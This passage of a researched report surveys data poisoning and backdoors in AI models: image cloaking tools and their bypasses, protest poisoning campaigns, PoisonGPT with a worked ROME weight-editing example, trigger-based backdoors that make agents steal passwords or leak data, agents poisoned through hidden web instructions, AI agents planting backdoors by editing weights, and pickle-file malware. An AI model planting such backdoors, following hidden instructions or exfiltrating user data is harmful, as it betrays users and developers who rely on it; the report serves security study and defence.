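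Poisoning one concept also damages related concepts, so a developer can't solve the problem by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' prompts. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL failed to draw the requested subject after an attack on one concept. Distance means how far apart two words are in the model's numerical representation of text.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | Failures with 100 poisoned pictures | Failures with 300 |
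|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Under 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no real damage, because clean models also fail up to 8% of the time.

Shan and colleagues report that poisoning many concepts at once can ruin a whole model. After they poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL's scores for image quality and for matching the prompt fell close to those of a program that outputs random noise. But this took 25,000 poisoned pictures, or one in five training pictures if the update used the usual 100,000 clean ones. Outsiders are unlikely to control that much of a commercial developer's data.

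### No known damage to a production model

Glaze reached a million downloads by July 2023, according to slides by Shan (2023), and more than 2.3 million by March 2024, according to VentureBeat. Nightshade reached 250,000 downloads in its first five days. These figures don't measure how many altered pictures artists posted, how many of those a developer collected, or how many were aimed at the same concept. An artist can't know whether a picture will end up in a dataset, unlike someone who buys the expired domains in Carlini and colleagues' study.

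As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade damaged a production image model. A company's testers would find it hard to miss a model that drew cats when asked for dogs. The developer could then return to an earlier version, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge, so the company might lose a training run without outsiders ever hearing of it. A simpler explanation for the lack of public evidence is that too few poisoned images reached any one model.

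It is also uncertain whether the programs work on newer systems. Shan and colleagues found that 200 pictures made with one model corrupted another at least 72% of the time, but all four models they tested were diffusion models available by 2023. Glaze's makers developed it with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion in mind, and Wilkowski (2026), in the Polish-language critical essay *AI poisoning*, asks whether it could work against multimodal models such as GPT or Gemini.

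### Simple ways round Glaze

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar programs, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against attempts to bypass them. It did not test Nightshade.

Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate versions on unprotected works. Paid participants from an online marketplace then saw pairs of generated pictures, one from each version, and chose the one that looked better or was closer to the artist's style. Participants would choose the picture from the version trained on protected works 50% of the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

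The most effective workaround was noisy upscaling. The copyist adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through a public program that enlarges pictures and cleans up noise, which also removes most of the cloak. After this, the median score across artists was about 40% or higher for all three protections, so most of their benefit was gone. The score was 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones, so contemporary artists were no better protected.

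Even without a workaround, Glaze protected less well when the researchers replaced the fine-tuning script from its own evaluation with a standard one. Artists can't control which script a copyist uses. With the standard script, volunteers preferred the picture from protected works 30% of the time, while Hönig and colleagues calculated that Glaze's original results implied at most 10%.

The study has some limits. The judges were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached didn't want to help show the weaknesses of tools they relied on. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary buyers' opinions matter too, because artists could lose them as customers. Protection also varied a lot between artists, and Glaze gives its users no way to check how well it works for them. The strongest result comes from letting a copyist try four methods and keep the best picture. This isn't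 a fair comparison, because the unprotected version had only one attempt.

Earlier, Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* reported bypassing the program in less than an hour. Spawning had an interest in the result because it runs a rival scheme that lets artists opt out of training, but the later study supports the finding. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reported that ordinary image-editing models can remove such changes, and warned that the threat may grow as those models improve.

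Hönig and colleagues think the basic problem is timing. An artist has to choose a protection before posting an image and can't change copies that others have already saved, so a copyist can wait years for a better way to remove the protection.

### LightShed detects and removes Nightshade

A company with billions of scraped pictures needs an automatic way to find the poisoned ones, and Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built one in *LightShed*. Since anyone can download Nightshade, they used it to make as many poisoned examples as they needed, then trained a model to recognise the pattern of changes. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed first decides whether a picture carries a known kind of poison, then works out what the changes look like and removes them.

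In tests, Foerster and colleagues' method detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, compared with 47% for Shan and colleagues' caption filter, and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, about two of every 10,000 poisoned pictures would get through, which is much too few to corrupt a concept. Foerster and colleagues report that the method also works on Glaze, and that one detector can recognise several kinds of protection.

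The Glaze team keeps its code secret to make attacks harder, but this offers little protection because an attacker only needs to run the program. A new version with a different pattern could evade a detector trained on the old one, at least until someone produces new examples. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* describes its aim as helping artists get stronger protection.

### The Chicago team's reply

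The Glaze Project accepts much of the criticism. Its website says Glaze will protect artists while slower legal efforts take hold, but is "not a permanent solution". After Hönig and colleagues shared their results, the project released version 2.1 to resist noisy upscaling. Hönig and colleagues reply that the update does not protect pictures already online, and that later attacks could defeat it.

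Nightshade's team would consider it a success if it made scraping without permission more expensive and less predictable, giving developers more reason to pay for a licence, even if it didn't break a model. Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning* quotes Ben Zhao, who leads the team, as saying that the tool is not "an end-all, extremely powerful weapon to kill these companies". Shan and colleagues add that a perfect detector would also be acceptable, because a developer who finds and discards the poisoned pictures is doing what the artist asked.

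That argument works against a filter that discards pictures, but LightShed also cleans them, so a developer can train on the result. The developer still has to run a detector over the collection, which probably costs little compared with training, though Shan and colleagues don't estimate it. Removing a protection is at least deliberate, and a company would find it harder to explain than careless copying.

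People other than artists could also use the technique. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Shan discussed how a carmaker could poison the term "luxury cars" so that models draw its own brand. He compared this with digital copy protection, which companies have also misused, but said artists currently have very little power.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 the technology site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted data to AI crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for training. According to Futurism's account of the report, an anonymous insider said the project's members work for major US AI companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed this.

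The project's aim is more radical than the Chicago team's, and paying for training data would not resolve its complaint. The people behind it agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and therefore "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider argued that only weapons are left, because regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

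In the Poison Fountain initiative, website owners hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the idea was inspired by research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be enough to poison a model.

That research supports the project less than it seems to. The 250-document study planted one narrow behaviour activated by a trigger. Poison Fountain has no trigger and aims to make a model worse in general, so its bad code has to compete with all the correct code on the web. A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News thread started by atomic128, raised a similar objection.

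Another commenter posted a sample, a short program that calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of about 6,371, and subtracts the satellite's altitude where it should add it. A reader could easily miss both errors, but the program fails when run. It is set up for Starlink satellites, which orbit at about 550 kilometres, and at that altitude the subtraction makes it take the arcsine of a number greater than one, which is undefined. A developer who runs code before training on it would discard this sample, but code that runs and gives a slightly wrong answer would be harder to catch.

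Some people in the thread said large developers have whole data-quality departments and could use the free poison to improve their filters. Others pointed out that the text is different every time, so a simple search for known phrases won't catch it.

### How far the corrupted text has spread

No one has published a measurement of how many sites serve Poison Fountain's data, how much of it crawlers have collected, or whether any model has trained on it. Programmers have built tools to spread the data. Miasma sends a scraper a page of it along with links that lead only to more of the same. The documentation for *miasma 0.1.14* tells website owners that AI companies "are already stealing your work". Another tool, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, adds the data to forums running Discourse software.

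Both tools can spare crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists pages crawlers should stay away from. The Discourse plugin adds its poisoned pages to that file by default, and *miasma 0.2.4* tells users to do the same, so that only crawlers that ignore the file will collect the poison. This makes the tools easier to justify but limits their reach. Shan and colleagues note that larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt, while smaller ones have little incentive to. If the large companies keep that promise, the poison will mostly miss the developers that the campaign most wants to harm.

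In a less technical campaign, members of the Reddit group r/poisonai invent absurd news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). One member posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, people who asked about this on the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary that said Trump was dead.

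The summary almost certainly came from retrieval, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the story. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported the error on 25 June, 18 days after the invented death, and DuckDuckGo uses models that other companies had already trained. Dellinger attributes the error partly to the activists and partly to a system that combined its sources badly. The false story affected a real product without changing the model's weights, and DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected the error.

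Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts are clearly satire. A person who gets a search engine's one-line summary instead of the full post can't see the joke.

### Self-defence, protest or sabotage

The self-defence argument is strongest for Glaze, because an artist changes only their own picture and inconveniences only people trying to copy their style. Thomson and colleagues extend the argument to data poisoning, which they see as a response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. They compare it to make-up worn to confuse facial recognition. But Nightshade, if it worked, would also spoil pictures for users who had copied nobody, whereas the make-up only hides the wearer's face.

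An article that Stuff (2026) republished places poisoning in the tradition of civil disobedience, alongside Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat on a segregated bus. It also mentions workers who broke farm machinery or put salt in hotel sugar bowls. The salt is the closer comparison because the guests tasted it. Parks acted openly and was arrested, whereas Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous and describe their project as a weapon. Sabotage seems a fair word for what they propose, whether or not the cause justifies it.

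Critics object mainly to the harm to bystanders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison, and that the bigger concern is the systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which may train on narrower data with fewer checks. Some people in the Hacker News thread feared that someone could die after following bad medical advice, or that only the richest companies could afford clean data. Supporters replied that people shouldn't rely on these models for such decisions anyway, and that losing trust in them would be good. So far, nobody has documented an injury or a serious loss from protest poisoning, and its benefit is also hypothetical.

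Wilkowski doubts that poisoning works as resistance. Protecting pictures one at a time depends on each artist knowing about the tools and using them, and developers can respond with better safeguards. Meanwhile, the models keep improving, which is what threatens creative workers.

Websites can also resist crawlers without publishing false information. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the internet company Cloudflare sends unwanted crawlers into a maze of generated pages to waste their time, and bases those pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. That precaution has not been proven to work.

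There is little legal guidance on this kind of poisoning. MediaNama reports that some web users have called Nightshade "tantamount to a cyberattack", but that is not a legal finding. Someone who posts an altered picture on their own site doesn't break into anyone's computer, because the developer's crawler downloads it. A declared intention to cause damage, like Poison Fountain's, might still count against the people who spread the data.

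US law is clearer about the scraping itself. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court ruled that the main US anti-hacking law probably does not prohibit copying data from a public website against the owner's wishes (Crocker, 2022, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*). Website owners can't count on that law to keep crawlers out, which helps explain why some poison their data instead. The ruling does not settle whether they may serve poisoned data to scrapers.

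## PoisonGPT and other tampered models and datasets published as tests

An artist who posts a poisoned picture can't control whether a developer trains on it. Someone who publishes a whole model controls every weight directly, but has to get people to use that copy instead of the original. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have made tampered models and datasets to show what attackers could do. Most of these tests show that tampering takes few resources and is hard to notice, but very few show that anyone outside the test relied on the tampered model or dataset.

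### A copy of GPT-J with one fact changed

In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights, to output the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Mithril uploaded its version to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from EleutherAI, the research group that made the original. Criminals have also used lookalike names to spread malware.

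*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023), Mithril's own account, illustrates the danger with an imaginary school that wants a history chatbot, downloads the model from the wrong address and gives it to students. When a student asks who first set foot on the Moon, the chatbot names Gagarin, but it answers another question correctly.

Mithril could not have replaced the real GPT-J, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload files under EleutherAI's name. The impersonation depended on a user mistyping or misreading the name. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge this and treat that step as optional. They were more concerned that a model could carry a false fact and still pass standard tests.

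In the terms used earlier, PoisonGPT is model poisoning with a targeted effect. It is often called a backdoor, but it has no secret trigger, so anyone who asks an ordinary question about the first Moon landing can get the false answer.

### How ROME edits a fact

Mithril made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022 for studying where language models store facts. ROME treats part of one layer as a memory of keys and values. The key is a list of numbers that the layer computes when the model reads a subject, such as "the first man who landed on the Moon". The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get the value, another list of numbers that carries information about the subject to later layers:

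v = W k

To change a fact, ROME first finds the key k\* that the model computes for the subject. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model finish the sentence with the new answer, here "Yuri Gagarin". Finally, it looks for a new matrix that returns v\* for k\* and changes the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W_new = W + (v\* − W k\*) uᵀ / (uᵀ k\*), where u = C⁻¹ k\*

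The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from a sample of ordinary text. If the columns of K are those keys, C = K Kᵀ. The term v\* − W k\* is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. For any other key k, the value changes by that difference multiplied by uᵀk / uᵀk\*, so it stays the same if uᵀk is zero. The change has rank one because all its columns are multiples of the same vector.

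A memory with only two numbers per key shows how this works. Let the value (1, 0) mean Armstrong, (0, 1) mean Aldrin and (−1, 0) mean Gagarin. The key for "first man on the Moon" is (1, 0) and the key for "second man on the Moon" is (1, 1). They overlap because the subjects are similar. With a semicolon between rows, the matrix that gives both correct answers is

W = [1 −1; 0 1]

The attacker wants the first key to return Gagarin, so the gap is (−1, 0) − (1, 0) = (−2, 0). For these two keys, C = [2 1; 1 1], which gives u = (1, −1) and uᵀk\* = 1. The change is the column (−2, 0) multiplied by the row (1, −1):

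W_new = [1 −1; 0 1] + [−2 2; 0 0] = [−1 1; 0 1]

The table compares this with a cruder edit that uses k\* itself instead of u. The last row is a reworded question about the first man, with a slightly different key.

| Question | Key | Before | Crude edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man on the Moon | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Armstrong | (−1, 0), Gagarin | (−1, 0), Gagarin |
| Second man on the Moon | (1, 1) | (0, 1), Aldrin | (−2, 1), closest to Gagarin | (0, 1), Aldrin |
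| First man, reworded | (1, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2), closest to Armstrong | (−1.2, 0.2), closest to Gagarin | (−0.8, 0.2), closest to Gagarin |

The crude edit damages the answer about Aldrin, but ROME leaves that answer unchanged because u is at right angles to Aldrin's key. The reworded question gets most of the change, which helps the attacker because users will phrase the question in many ways. But the answer to an unrelated question with a similar key would change too.

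In GPT-J, each key has 16,384 numbers, and the matrix has about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model. The model has learned about far more than 16,384 subjects, so an edit can't leave every other key exactly as it was, but ROME keeps the average disturbance small.

### A benchmark on another subject

Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model can recognise hateful statements, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. They concluded that if the original passed a safety threshold, the poisoned copy would pass it too.

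This is a fair criticism of any hub that might rely on general benchmarks to find tampered models. However, ToxiGen contains no questions about astronauts, so a large change in the score would have been surprising. The result is also weak evidence that the edit left other facts intact. To support the claim that the model remains accurate on everything except the target, Mithril would have needed to test related facts, such as the second man on the Moon or Gagarin's flight. A short history quiz might have exposed the edit, but only if it included a question about the first man on the Moon.

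Hugging Face disabled the repository, *EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B*, after Mithril publicly said that the model was malicious. The notice on the repository's page says that it broke the platform's terms of service and content guidelines. Mithril kept a copy available under its own name for testing. The episode shows that Hugging Face would remove a model after being told it was malicious, but not that Hugging Face could have found the edit itself.

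There is no evidence that the false answer misled anyone who hadn't heard of the test. The disabled page shows no likes and three followers, which doesn't measure downloads but is consistent with the chief executive's view that production use was unlikely. Mithril also used its account of PoisonGPT to promote AICert, a tool it was building to give cryptographic proof of which data and code had produced a model, and invited readers to join the waiting list.

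### Backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning

PoisonGPT used ROME, a more specialised technique than the attack required. An attacker can make a model repeat a falsehood, or misbehave at a trigger, by fine-tuning it on a few examples with standard tools. Several later tests used this method.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a public demonstration that went offline in March 2025. When asked to detect phishing, the model classified every email from its maker's web domain as safe, even malicious ones. The maker kept the model's structure and the code for running it the same as in a clean version, so the files would look normal to someone who inspected them without studying the weights.

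In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg used a small version of Alibaba's open model Qwen to control an agent, a program that lets a model take actions with software tools. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user typed "summarize today's meetings", it told the agent to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. An office worker could easily type that phrase by chance, so the attacker would not need access to the victim's conversation to trigger the attack.

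The trigger can also be a situation. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained coding models to add a potentially malicious payload only when they edited the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models added it to every kernel change and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear reported the cheapest of these tests. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the code-security company Semgrep. According to the fullest account, by the Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026), she first trained a model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when she told it to switch back. She then gave it ten examples of insecure code. The model began to regularly produce a flaw that could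 let an outsider run commands on the victim's computer, even in response to new requests and in subject areas the examples didn't cover.

| Test | Reported effort | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* | Fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics card | Malicious email from one domain passed as safe |
| Goldberg | One day, including failed approaches | Agent told to steal passwords after a common phrase |
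| AISLE | 14 minutes to a few hours per model on one graphics card | Payload in 100% of Linux kernel edits |
| Paxton-Fear | Ten examples, about an hour and less than $100 | Insecure code in answers to many kinds of request |

Ten examples were enough for Paxton-Fear, compared with the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, because Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a finished model. In fine-tuning, ten examples can make up all or most of the new data, whereas the 250 documents had to influence a model during pre-training, among billions of words of other text. The finished model had also already learned to write both secure and insecure code, so the training only had to change which kind it tended to write.

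Her result is hard to check. SecurityLab based its report on her posts on X, and the report doesn't name the model or give the rate at which the flaw appeared before or after training. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) repeats her cost and time figures without independently confirming them. The general result is believable because other people have done similar things, but her observation that larger models were easier to change needs support from runs on several model sizes.

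SecurityLab calls the result a backdoor, but the behaviour it describes has no trigger, since the model wrote insecure code for all kinds of requests. The lack of a trigger makes the flaw more dangerous for an unsuspecting user but easier for a tester to find, because it would show up in the model's answers to ordinary coding tasks. SecurityLab mentions no upload, so this was a laboratory experiment and deceived nobody.

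David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, had published a test the month before that is easier to check because he released the code. His model secretly sent data out through an email tool while it worked on drug-development tasks. Kaplan wrote *The Mole in the Model* (2026) in response to companies that run Chinese open models on their own machines and believe this keeps their data safe. Local hosting stops the model's maker from seeing the prompts directly, but it gives less protection when the model controls an agent that can send email.

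### Weight editing since PoisonGPT

Editing still has one advantage over fine-tuning, because it needs no training run. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers used it in a technique called Lazarus, which makes an agent carry out an attacker's command when a trigger appears. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Lazarus requires no retraining, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the attacker needs to edit fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the network. Lazarus changes what an agent does on a computer, whereas PoisonGPT changed a statement of fact. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and hide a trigger in the chat template.

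In the same research, Microsoft found that agents running on the most capable models could inspect the edited weights and spot the anomaly. An edit to so few neurons may be harder to detect with a benchmark but easier to find by inspection, because the altered weights stand out from the ones around them. Nine months before this finding, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) had provided the basis for a backdoor scanner.

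AI agents can also do the editing. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study from Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 received a plain-language description of the backdoor and worked out the edits themselves. The researchers controlled the five models attacked, all open models that read both images and text, some of which websites can use to moderate content. Each backdoor cost less than $30. The attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time and changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, or about 9,000 numbers in a model with three billion. Mithril's staff had to know about ROME and choose which fact in a layer to rewrite, but using agents removes most of the need for such expertise.

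Pillar Security, an AI security company, announced another backdoor for open language models, BadEngram, in October 2026. This claim has weaker public support. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) is labeled as drafted by an AI assistant from the company's announcement, then checked and revised by an editor, so it can't serve as a separate test of the attack. Like Mithril, Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem, which is a reason to look for released code or an outside replication before relying on the claim. The announcement doesn't show that BadEngram has deceived any user.

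### The dataset that stayed online for six months

The tests above all altered models, but *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, a blog post from May 2026, describes a test at the supplied-dataset tier. Its author reports uploading a dataset of 1,050 Python code samples in October 2025, 50 of which contained a dangerous function. The dataset's name, description and tags imitated those of a popular one, and its page described the data as "filtered for quality".

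The author counted 2,400 downloads by March 2026, with a peak of 720 in January. Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of the author's report in April. When the author asked the company to warn the people who had downloaded it, the company replied that it had no mechanism for doing so.

If the account is accurate, this is the only test in this group likely to have deceived strangers, since people downloaded the data without knowing what was in it. It was also ethically questionable, because the author left harmful training data in public for six months with no way to reach anyone who had used it.

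Readers can check very little of the account because the dataset's page is gone, the picture in the post is an AI-generated mock-up, and the post contains no copy of the correspondence with Hugging Face. The author also complains of finding no way to see sample rows before downloading a dataset, though Hugging Face has long offered a viewer for this on its dataset pages. This doesn't show that the author invented the test, but the only source for the download figures is one unsupported statement.

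Even if the figure of 2,400 downloads is correct, fewer people may have used the dataset. Automated programs copy public datasets, and one person's script may download the same files every time it runs. Some people will have looked at the data and decided not to use it. The author doesn't know of any model trained on the dataset, and apparently did not train one to test whether the poison worked.

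The planted function makes the finished program run a command when it receives a certain string of text. A model trained on the samples might learn to write such programs, but the string would activate those programs rather than the model. The post is therefore not quite right to call the function a backdoor in the model's weights.

To make adoption detectable, the author included a particular GitHub username in every poisoned sample. If a model later produced that name in code it generated, this would be good evidence that it had trained on the dataset. The post doesn't report any model doing so.

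### Poisoned training data for agents

A dataset for training agents records actions, such as clicking a link or calling a software tool, along with what the agent saw before each one. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) studied how an attacker could poison this training. The team, mostly from the software company ServiceNow and the Canadian institute Mila, compared three attackers with different access.

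| Attacker | What the attacker supplies | Poison in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Records of an agent's actions | Varying amounts, added to 4,000 clean records of customer-service tasks or 45,000 of web browsing |
| Model publisher | A starting model that already has a backdoor | Half of that model's training records for customer service, or a quarter for browsing |
| Owner of a website or tool | Content that misleads an agent while it collects data for the developer | 200 of 4,000 customer-service records, or 1,242 of 54,000 browsing records |

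The third attack is new and doesn't require direct access to the dataset. To save money, developers have a strong model, the teacher, carry out tasks and then train a cheaper model on the records. An attacker who controls a web page can hide instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, the bad action goes into the records, and the cheaper model learns to repeat it whenever the same trigger appears. The attack can affect every copy of the trained agent, whereas an ordinary hidden instruction affects one session.

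In all three attacks, the trigger is harmless-looking text in something the agent reads, such as a hidden part of a web page. The main malicious action was sending a user's confidential information to the attacker's server. Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the agent did this when the trigger was present and how often it completed its normal tasks. They count a backdoor as stealthy if both rates are high, because a customer would then see an agent that works well.

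A small number of poisoned records made agents leak information more than 80% of the time. The attacks got past four guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs or actions for danger, and one method that examines model weights. Sending data to an outside server is normal for a business agent, so a guardrail often can't recognize a leak from the action alone.

The model publisher's attack tests whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues report that this attack worked too, so the customer's own fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. However, they had poisoned the model very heavily, and a weaker backdoor might fade sooner. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing its tasks. The agent got better at the tasks but kept the backdoor. This is not very surprising, because a reward for finishing a task does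 not penalize leaking data along the way.

The experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters in simulated shops, airlines and websites, so they deceived no real customers. The share of poisoned pages is probably the least realistic number. The teacher model would have to encounter hostile content in 2.3% to 5% of its records, which would be hard for an attacker with only a few websites to achieve if the teacher browses widely. It would be easier if the developer collected data from only a handful of sites and tools.

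A year later, *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), applied the same concern to coding agents. It discusses attacks on post-training, the stage that turns a general model into a useful assistant or agent. It describes two suppliers a developer might wrongly trust, one of a poisoned dataset and the other of a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Either can lead to remote code execution, in which the attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Coding agents are attractive targets because their users routinely allow them to run commands.

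*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) measures how much poison such a backdoor needs and whether it survives clean training. Zhang trained three versions of Qwen3 from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and poisoned only the pre-training text. The later training, which turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, was clean. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger appeared. The smaller models did so less often, which agrees with Paxton-Fear's observation about size, though that observation concerned a different kind of attack.

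Zhang's backdoor therefore survived later training, which the 250-document study had not tested. But 0.1% of the training data is a large share for an outsider to poison, hundreds of times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of that study's largest model. Zhang's attack still had some success at 0.0005%, but the 92% figure does not apply at that level. Commercial models also go through much longer post-training than a small experimental agent.

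### From upload to adoption

Mithril's upload showed that a stranger could put an edited model on a public hub under a misleading name. For that model to mislead a student, a developer would also have had to choose it over the official one and keep it after testing, and a student would have had to ask it about the Moon landing and believe the answer. Mithril tested none of these later steps, and many attacks would fail because no developer would choose the edited copy.

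Checking a model file's hash blocks most accidental substitutions. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so software that accepts only the original release's hash will never load the altered copy. The post replies to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which argues that people can't predict a model's behaviour from its weights and that the industry needs independent auditors. Both are right, but about different users. A hash protects a company that knows which file it wants, but it can't show whether the original was safe.

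Comparing hashes also doesn't help people who want an altered model. Many users look for "abliterated" models, from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. These models have different weights by design, so a hash that differs from the original's doesn't reveal a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, some with millions of downloads. Individuals uploaded most of them. The security company ProjectDiscovery, quoted in Schneier's *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), calls abliteration the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them.

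An attacker who added a backdoor to a popular abliterated model would therefore be much more likely to attract users than Mithril was with a misspelled name. Removing the backdoor could be difficult. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 test models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction as they ran. A direction based on general questions about deception worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

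The popularity of these models shows that people will run weights altered by strangers, but not that any of those strangers planted a backdoor. On 10 July 2026, about a week before Paxton-Fear's test made the news, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

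## Model files that carry malware on public hubs

Some model formats can hold ordinary computer code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, so an attacker who publishes a model can harm the people who download it without changing its weights. Criminals have long spread malware through software packages in much the same way. Security companies have repeatedly found malicious model files on Hugging Face since 2024, and one campaign earned its operator several thousand dollars.

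### How opening a pickle file runs code

To save a trained model, a program converts it into a string of bytes that another program can turn back into a model. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out one at a time. For a model's weights, the instructions do roughly the following.

1. Store the name of a layer for later use.
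2. Find a particular function in a particular Python library. In an honest file, this is a PyTorch function that rebuilds a block of numbers.
3. Store the function's inputs, such as the shape of the block and the place where its numbers are kept.
4. Call the function with those inputs.
5. Attach the result to the layer's name, then repeat the process for the next layer.

Steps 2 and 4 create the danger. Whoever makes the file chooses the function, and Python comes with functions that can start any program on the computer. If an attacker names one of those, the loading program calls it just as it would call the PyTorch function. The attack can succeed before the model finishes loading. The attacker's code runs with the user's permissions, so it can usually read the user's files and passwords.

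Pickle calls functions to rebuild objects because this is a general method that works for any kind of Python object. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, adopted pickle so that developers could save almost any model without designing a file format. Python's makers warn people to open pickle files only from sources they trust. The security company ReversingLabs points out that this rule conflicts with the purpose of an open hub, where people download files from strangers.

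### Safetensors and weights-only loading

Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a list of each block's name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. To load a block of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers at two bytes each, the loading program goes to the stated position and copies 2,000,000 bytes. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use it to make the loading program run code.

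Weights-only loading makes old pickle files safer to open. The loader allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights, and stops with an error if the file calls any other. PyTorch has loaded files this way by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

Neither protection checks how the model behaves. PoisonGPT, which gives a false answer about the Moon landing, could be saved as a safetensors file and would load without a warning.

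Code can also reach users through Python files supplied with a model's weights, which some makers include because standard software can't run their model's new design. Users of Hugging Face's Transformers library must turn on a setting called trust_remote_code to let these files run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice on Hugging Face and other hubs. JFrog (2025), a company that sells software-security tools, describes two more routes. One is the Lambda layer, a part of a model built with the Keras library that can hold any Python function, and the other is a harmless-looking model that fetches a malicious one.

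| Where the code is | When it runs | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file of weights | On loading | Safetensors or weights-only loading |
| Lambda layer in a Keras model | On loading or when the model makes a prediction | Loading only the weights and not the whole model |
| Python files supplied with the model | On loading, if the user allows it | Leaving trust_remote_code off |
| A second model that the first one fetches | On loading | Refusing the second download |

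Flaws in the loading software can defeat these protections. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (June 2026) reported that an attacker could run code through a model's configuration file even when the user had turned trust_remote_code off. The security company Pluto Security disclosed the flaw.

### JFrog's hundred models

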